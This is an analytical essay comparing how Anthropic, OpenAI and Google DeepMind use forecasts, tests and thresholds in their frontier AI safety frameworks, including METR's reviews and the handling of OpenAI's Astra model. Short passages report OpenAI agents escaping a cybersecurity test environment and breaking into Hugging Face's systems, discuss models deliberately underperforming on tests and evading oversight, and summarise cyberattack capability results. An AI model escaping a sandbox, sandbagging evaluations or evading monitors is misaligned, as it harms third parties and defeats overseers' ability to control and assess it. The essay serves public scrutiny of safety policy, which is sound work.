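Version 3.0 (February 2026) was a complete rewrite of the policy. Anthropic (2026) said it was meant to keep what had worked, fix what had not and make the company's decisions easier to scrutinise. Version 3.0 replaced the schedule of tests at multiples of effective compute with risk reports, which cover all the company's released models and its riskier internal ones, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

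The policy also dropped the unconditional promise not to train without safeguards. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

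Anthropic still promises to delay in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

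These promises do not cover a close race against at least one careless rival, when a pause would be hardest, so Anthropic could continue in that case. It says that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where no promise applies. After readers found the wording of version 3.0 unclear, version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic is free to pause in such cases, though any company can do that without a policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that others already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

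Nothing clearly replaces the informal estimates. A risk report must contain test results, an assessment of the remaining risk and plans for monitoring it, but it need not include a general prediction of what the next model will be able to do. The exception, which again concerns competitors, applies if Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with them. It must then compare its "current and future model capabilities" with theirs.

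The new system relies on outsiders being able to judge the reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in the first report, from February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the report depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

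Mowshowitz was more favourable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the next report (August 2026), he wrote that he was sceptical at first but changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. Both judgements can be right, because the reports give outsiders much more to dispute but do not commit Anthropic to doing anything if outsiders are unconvinced.

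### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for AI systems that significantly advance AI development, because Anthropic feared that such systems could produce new abilities faster than it could test for them. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating AI research.

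The second threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the usual rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Anthropic compares this rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration. Because of the words "or expect", Anthropic can meet this threshold on a forecast alone, before it has trained any model that would show the speed-up.

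The policy gives a numerical example of doubling the rate of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Two normal years of progress in one year would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81.

This is a much higher bar than doubling the productivity of researchers. If compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took the calculation a step further. Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. In a simple model where the two inputs matter equally, research output is proportional to

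√(labour × experimental compute)

so to triple the output with the same compute, the labour has to grow ninefold. Cotra gives a range of about four to nine times, and raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. The figure is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report from their internal models. If Cotra is roughly right, researchers will be working about ten times as fast by the time the threshold is met, which is late for a warning.

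Anthropic has revised its definition of the threshold twice since February 2026. In version 3.0, it wrote of compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it decided that the threshold is not met if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because there would then be little reason to expect further acceleration. AI could therefore be doing most of the research without the company having met the threshold, as long as something else was holding progress back. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

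### The August report and METR's reviews

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. It was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

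METR saw both versions and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward the view that it had not done so by July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported METR's calculation that the private report's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR considered that the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but with a threshold at exactly two and so much uncertainty, "about two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested.

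The review came from a larger investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until October 29, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

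METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's recent internal models.

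Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been better than its scores showed, which would make the acceleration smaller than it looks, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

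The cause of the acceleration also matters under the policy. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

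Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone doing it. But the published index is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling, and the evidence that led METR to settle on a doubling is largely missing.

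Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found this unexpected, and noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

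### Meeting the threshold on expectation

Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. An S-1 has to describe the risks to the company's business, and Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. In the October 26 version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the general pace of its progress, not on the performance of its existing models.

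The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". (A system card is the report on a model's tests that accompanies its release.) Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

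There is a good case for letting an expectation count. According to the filing, much of Anthropic's evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished, so a company that waits for the scores will apply its safeguards too late. METR's finding about July supports this, since four months later it was still unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July.

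The weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic can examine the expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It had shown METR forecasts of a future model's metrics but did not let METR discuss them. Without a figure or a date, no later result could prove the expectation wrong. Zinner also found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

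### What meeting the threshold required

The policy lists what Anthropic will do at the threshold. Anthropic will run "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It will examine Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings. It will get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It will report on all of this, subject to review by at least one qualified and disinterested outside party.

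Some of these measures were in place before November. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had launched the moonshot projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record the goal of outperforming the bug bounty as complete on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic had built an automated system for attacking its safeguards and compared its results with those of bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The purpose of a forecast is to have measures ready before they are needed, but having them ready also means that the declaration changed less than the list suggests.

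It is less clear whether the stricter duties apply. Full external review is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, which the policy defines as a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has concluded that its expected progress crosses the threshold, but has tentatively said that Mythos 5.2 does not. On a literal reading, the review is not compulsory until Anthropic concludes that a specific model has crossed it. The promise to delay covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors or they all have strong protections. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold are far more demanding. They include security that would defeat top-tier states and strong evidence that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, but Anthropic has not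 committed to following them unilaterally. In the filing, it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

None of the measures Anthropic planned for the threshold requires it to delay, shrink or redesign a training run, though it did postpone its next pretraining run that November. The company's version log includes no mention of a run that Anthropic changed because of the informal estimates introduced in 2024.

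The log contains one earlier case in which a judgement about future models had a definite consequence. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could fully automate entry-level AI research, which was then one of its thresholds. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the first in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already trained.

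## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), relied on forecasts more explicitly than Anthropic's policy did. It required OpenAI to act once the company expected a model to become dangerous, even if no test had yet shown the danger. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept this duty for the most dangerous level of capability and weakened it for the level below. OpenAI promised another revision in August 2026, but no third version appears to have followed by early December.

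Like Anthropic's policy, the framework is voluntary. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse the decision.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
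| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed interval |
| Forecast of "high" | Stronger security by the time the model gets there, and no release until safeguards cut the risk to medium | Start work on safeguards |
| Forecast of "critical" | Safeguards that cut the risk to high by the time the model gets there | Extra safeguards during development |

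### The beta

OpenAI gave each model two scores in every risk category, one without safeguards and one with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

OpenAI promised to test as often as necessary to catch any significant change in ability, and at least whenever effective compute had more than doubled. It would catch a dangerous ability sooner than Anthropic, whose interval was a fourfold increase, but it set no buffer. Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A copy tested just below that level would pass, and the next test would come at about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Getting there would take another 140 days on the 100,000 chips of the earlier example, and for most of that time OpenAI would be training a dangerous model without knowing it.

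OpenAI noted that many safeguards, such as stronger security, take a long time to build, so it planned to forecast risks in advance. It assigned its Preparedness team to study how dangerous abilities grow with scale and to report monthly to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, with early warnings where needed.

Three rules in the beta applied if a model had reached a risk level or was "forecasted to reach" it. At the high level, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft and hold back the release until safeguards had reduced the risk. At the critical level, it needed safeguards good enough to bring the risk back to high. A forecast alone could therefore require stronger security. However, the security and the critical-level safeguards only had to be in place by the time the model reached the relevant level, so a forecast required OpenAI to prepare but not necessarily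 to stop.

In a worked example in the beta, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models. Revised scaling estimates then suggest that cyber risk will become critical within six months, when a new model finishes training. The chief executive accepts the forecast, and OpenAI stops training that model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at high. The example closely resembles the procedure that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed seven months earlier. It is stricter than the rule it illustrates, which only required the safeguards to be ready in time. OpenAI never defined how likely an outcome had to be to count as "forecasted", so it could have avoided either duty by calling its forecast uncertain.

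### What OpenAI kept in 2025

Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. It replaced model autonomy with a narrower category for AI self-improvement and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified. It also removed persuasion, which OpenAI said needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The beta's critical level for persuasion had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and he thought OpenAI still had to do its share even if society also needed to respond.

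Version 2 still uses forecasts in several places. If forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm during development, OpenAI will run the framework's tests on an unfinished copy. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before formally deciding that the model has crossed it. The advisory group can recommend longer-term investments that upcoming models are likely to need. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the model needs additional safety and security controls during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

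The beta required OpenAI to have security in place by the time a model reached high. Version 2 requires strong security for models that cross the High threshold, including during development, but a forecast of High only obliges OpenAI to begin working on safeguards, with no deadline for finishing them. The changelog lists twelve main changes, but omits both this one and the removal of the requirement to test at every doubling of compute. OpenAI may have had a good reason to remove that requirement, since it observed elsewhere in the document that advances in reasoning were producing new abilities with less training than before. Tests at those intervals would miss some of these abilities, but version 2 sets no other testing schedule.

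OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the update set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, credits the new one with clearer thinking about tests and safeguards and with taking the dangers of internal deployment more seriously. But it objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework commits OpenAI to little.

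In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The document has its own risk tiers, including a set for harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework had dropped. But OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

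### Adjusting to careless rivals

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that comparison.

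The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly, and noted that OpenAI already faced accusations of lowering its standards. An obvious objection is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI responds in the clause that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. It says staying more protective than the rival is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety".

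OpenAI's answer is reasonable for misuse after release, because withholding a dangerous ability does less good if criminals can already get it from someone else's model. But the answer doesn't help much with the dangers of development. A rival's poor security doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to keep an unreleased model on a badly protected server, or stop that model from misbehaving during a test. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also means little if the rival has almost none. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a similar weakness, since its promises to delay also depend on competitors. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about its first Critical model.

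### Why Critical requires foresight

At the High level, OpenAI needs strong security while it develops a model and effective safeguards before it releases one. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards against severe harm during development. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, for which it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate standards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

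Forecasting a Critical model before the training run lets OpenAI write the standards and build secure facilities in advance, instead of pausing an expensive run to do so after a test reveals the model's capabilities.

A rule that applies only when a model is about to be released can come too late, because a model can do damage before then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

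The Critical threshold for self-improvement has a similar timing problem. OpenAI would count a model as Critical if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator, and Anthropic described much of its own evidence of acceleration the same way.

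### When OpenAI knew about Astra

Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It based this on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. The model was already in development, so OpenAI's first public warning came from a measurement rather than a forecast made before training.

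None of OpenAI's three posts about Astra in August and early September mentions an earlier forecast of the rating. The company had some general reasons to expect it. In 2025 it had written that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had also predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models. Its internal reports may contain a prediction for Astra, but no public source shows whether anyone made one, how probable they thought a Critical rating was, or whether the prediction affected the decision to train the model.

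In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described the safeguards, testing and security it was adding in the expectation that they would reach it. In August 2026, it cited this as a precedent for its response to Astra. By then, however, it was strengthening security around a model that might already have crossed the relevant threshold.

It is also unclear who was responsible for forecasting by then. The beta had assigned forecasting to the Preparedness team, but version 2 does not name a team for it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to its head of safety.

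### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed several parts of its research that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) connects the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards a model for successful outputs) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this pause as following the incident, which suggests that the expected rating was not the main cause.

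In direct response to the August 7 assessment, OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. The rules covered isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's parameters. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

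However, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra that met the new requirements. Whether this complied with version 2 depends on when the instruction to halt took effect. If it applied from August 7, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the company should have stopped until it had specified the necessary standards. If it applied only once OpenAI was sure, on September 1, OpenAI could say that the safeguards were already in place. The separate clause on models "forecasted" to reach Critical requires additional safeguards, which OpenAI introduced.

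OpenAI came closest to making a decision before training with later versions of Astra. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It restarted the run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Its accounts leave it unclear whether the run had begun before the pause, since in August it called the run "planned" and in September it said it had "restarted" it. Either way, OpenAI delayed a large run because of what it had learned from existing models. This is one of the main uses Shevlane and colleagues had in mind for a training risk assessment, although OpenAI did not publish a forecast of what the run would produce.

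Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to do this before any model reached Critical, but it released Astra under version 2 on September 3. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, groups the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and has no separate heading for a judgement before training.

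### How strong the evidence for the rating is

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether Astra could attack well-protected software without human guidance. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and supervised it only for safety and to check its results. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

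*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, found a large improvement over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. In tests against real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

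OpenAI changed the definition of Critical between the beta and Version 2. In the beta, a model could qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only for many hardened, real-world critical systems. Astra might not have met the older wording, although both versions also count a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. A 2023 forecast of when a model would become Critical would therefore have been about a somewhat different event.

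Irregular also tested whether the models could carry out a full attack, including planning it and recovering from failures. The average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Anthropic's models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. On expert-level tasks that test single skills, it succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete those tasks before April 2025. With abilities growing that quickly, a forecast made months before a training run could soon be out of date.

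OpenAI's experts and Irregular tested a version of Astra that already existed, so their results are evidence about whether the Critical rating was right, but not about whether OpenAI foresaw it.

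## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, bases its safety policy on tests of existing models rather than on a forecast for each new one. It sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level of capability, so that the alert should come before a later model reaches that level. It introduced this system in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, Google was the third frontier AI company to adopt a safety framework. The framework is voluntary, and Google's own governance bodies apply it.

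Google has revised the framework three times. The latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, from April 2026.

| Version | When Google tests | Judgement before training | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | A plan to forecast when models will reach the thresholds | Hold development or release, or add measures such as more precise tests |
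| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and when a model may be exceptionally more capable | Estimate likely abilities and risks "where appropriate" | The response "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Before the first external release, and after a material increase in performance | None stated | No hold mentioned, but further development depends on adequate security |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external release, with a check for large changes after later post-training runs | None stated | As in 3.0 |

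### How the alarm works

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To define one, it works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm in an area such as cybersecurity, then identifies the minimum set of abilities the model would need. Version 1.0 had seven CCLs. A model would reach one of them if it could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security.

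Google then designs early-warning tests for these abilities and chooses an alert threshold, a test result that a model should reach before it reaches the CCL. Testers give the model tools and other aids because later users will do the same.

If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and writes a response plan. Most plans consist of stronger security against theft of the model's parameters and safeguards against misuse. Before generally releasing a model that has reached the CCL itself, Google must also make a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

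Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets Google update the alert threshold if it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical capability level (CCL). This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy. But the framework sets no minimum distance between the threshold and the CCL, so Google could move the threshold too close without breaking its own rules.

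Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Google uses early-warning tests to see how close a model is to these levels, but it promises alert thresholds only for CCLs.

### A sixfold interval and a sixfold margin

In version 1.0, Google said it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, a form of post-training. According to a footnote, Google had to be confident that a model would trigger the alarm before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of a CCL.

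Google DeepMind estimated that six times the effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is parameters and D is training tokens, gives a similar answer. If a developer increases training data in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so six times the compute trains a model √6, or about 2.4, times as large.

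Suppose again that a model becomes dangerous at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. The tests should then trigger an alert by 10²⁶. A copy tested just below 10²⁶ could pass without one, and the next test would be due just below 6 × 10²⁶, about 117 days later on the 100,000 chips of the earlier example. Google would then get its warning with almost no room to stop before the model reached the CCL. Anthropic's original policy had the same buffer but a fourfold interval, which left a factor of 1.5 in effective compute in which to stop.

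Google could have set the alarm earlier. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the buffer as "at least 6x". A larger buffer would have been useful, because version 1.0 did not explain what would happen if a model used up both the sixfold scale allowance and the three-month allowance between tests. At the rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, three months adds a factor of about 1.3. Combined with the sixfold increase in scale, that makes about 7.8, which is more than a sixfold buffer would cover.

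### From fixed intervals to judgement

Google dropped both figures in February 2025. In version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it promised to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. It could test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress became too fast for the safety buffer. Unlike a fixed margin, a flexible one can be adjusted when the pace of progress changes, but outsiders lost the figures they needed to check whether Google was testing often enough.

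Version 2.0 is the only version of the framework in which Google said it would, where appropriate, assess the likelihood of dangerous abilities and risks "before and during training". Google did not say how it would do this, who would be responsible or what would follow from the results. Version 1.0 had listed forecasting the arrival of CCLs among its plans for future work, but version 2.0 omitted that plan. Version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published seven months after version 2.0, leaves out the clause about training, as does version 3.1. Google may still make assessments before training internally.

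Version 3.0 tied the full risk assessment to a model's first external release. Google would repeat it for a later version of the model that had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 added the condition that the improvement must also be large enough to undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. To check this, Google compares copies of the model after completing a post-training run, using factors such as their size and general benchmark results. Version 3.0 also listed the end of a pretraining run as an example of when to check.

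These rules leave a gap for internal deployment. Under version 3.1, once a model has reached one of the thresholds for AI research or loss of control, Google must review the risk before using it for high-risk internal work, such as automating AI research. But the full assessment that would show whether a model has reached a threshold is required only before external release. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test earlier.

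### What the margin assumes

This differs from forecasting a planned run. The alert threshold is the test score at which a model reaches a CCL, minus a warning margin. A model that scores just below the threshold does not trigger an alert. The next model that Google tests will then stay below the CCL only if its score is higher by no more than the margin.

Google therefore only has to predict the largest gain it is likely to make between tests. This is much easier than predicting what a particular model will be able to do, and Google can base the estimate on its past models. But an alert threshold doesn't take into account a planned run's compute, data and training methods, as a forecast of that run would. Google would apply the same threshold whether the next run was twice or twenty times as large as the last, unless someone adjusted it.

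The assumption is reasonable if Google tests often, its models improve in moderate steps, the relevant scores rise gradually, and the testers bring out most of what a model can do. A company that trains each model much like the last, with somewhat more compute, may meet these conditions for years.

The assumption can fail if the gap between tests is long or the training method is new. A margin measured in pretraining compute would have been a poor guide to the abilities of OpenAI's o1-mini, the small reasoning model described earlier. The margin also fails if an ability appears without warning or if a model deliberately does badly on the tests. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this last possibility, within its discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

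A very wide margin would protect against some of these failures, but it would also trigger alerts for many models that are far from dangerous. Google would then have to investigate each alert or become less vigilant. A good forecast of the planned run could help, since Google could widen the margin before an unusually large run and narrow it afterward.

### If the safeguards are not ready

Google DeepMind has weakened its promise about what to do when a model nears a CCL before the safeguards are ready. In version 1.0, it said it would put further development or release on hold, or introduce additional measures to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. These measures could include more precise early-warning tests, so the company did not always have to stop. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 removed the reference to a hold, and version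 3.1 did not restore it.

Google now has only a general duty to write a response plan when a model crosses an alert threshold. Stricter conditions apply once a model has reached a CCL. Google may then develop it further if its security meets the recommended level, or if Google judges the security adequate for another reason. Safeguards against misuse are not required until external release. This implies that Google should stop developing a model whose security is inadequate, although this is not explicit in version 3.1. The security condition does not apply to a model that Google only expects to reach a CCL. OpenAI, by comparison, requires extra safeguards during development once it forecasts that a model will become Critical.

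To argue that its security is adequate, Google may point out that it matches the security of other models with similar abilities. This is a low standard if the whole industry protects its models badly. Version 2.0 was more explicit about rivals and warned that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google removed that warning in version 3.0.

The latest version also requires Google to prepare less in advance. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches a threshold. The difficulty is real, but an early warning is useful mainly because it gives the developer time to build safeguards, and Google will lose some of that time if it waits to choose them.

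Google may never tell governments that a model has met an early-warning threshold. In 2024 it was exploring policies for notifying outside bodies when this happened. Since version 2.0, it has said only that it aims to inform the authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

### Gemini 4 Argon

The measured size of a jump in capability can depend heavily on which earlier model is the baseline. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an independent test report from September 30, gave Argon, which Google was then rolling out to selected users, 53 points on an index of general ability. That was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which came out more than seven months earlier and was Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, but only 12 points above the more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash.

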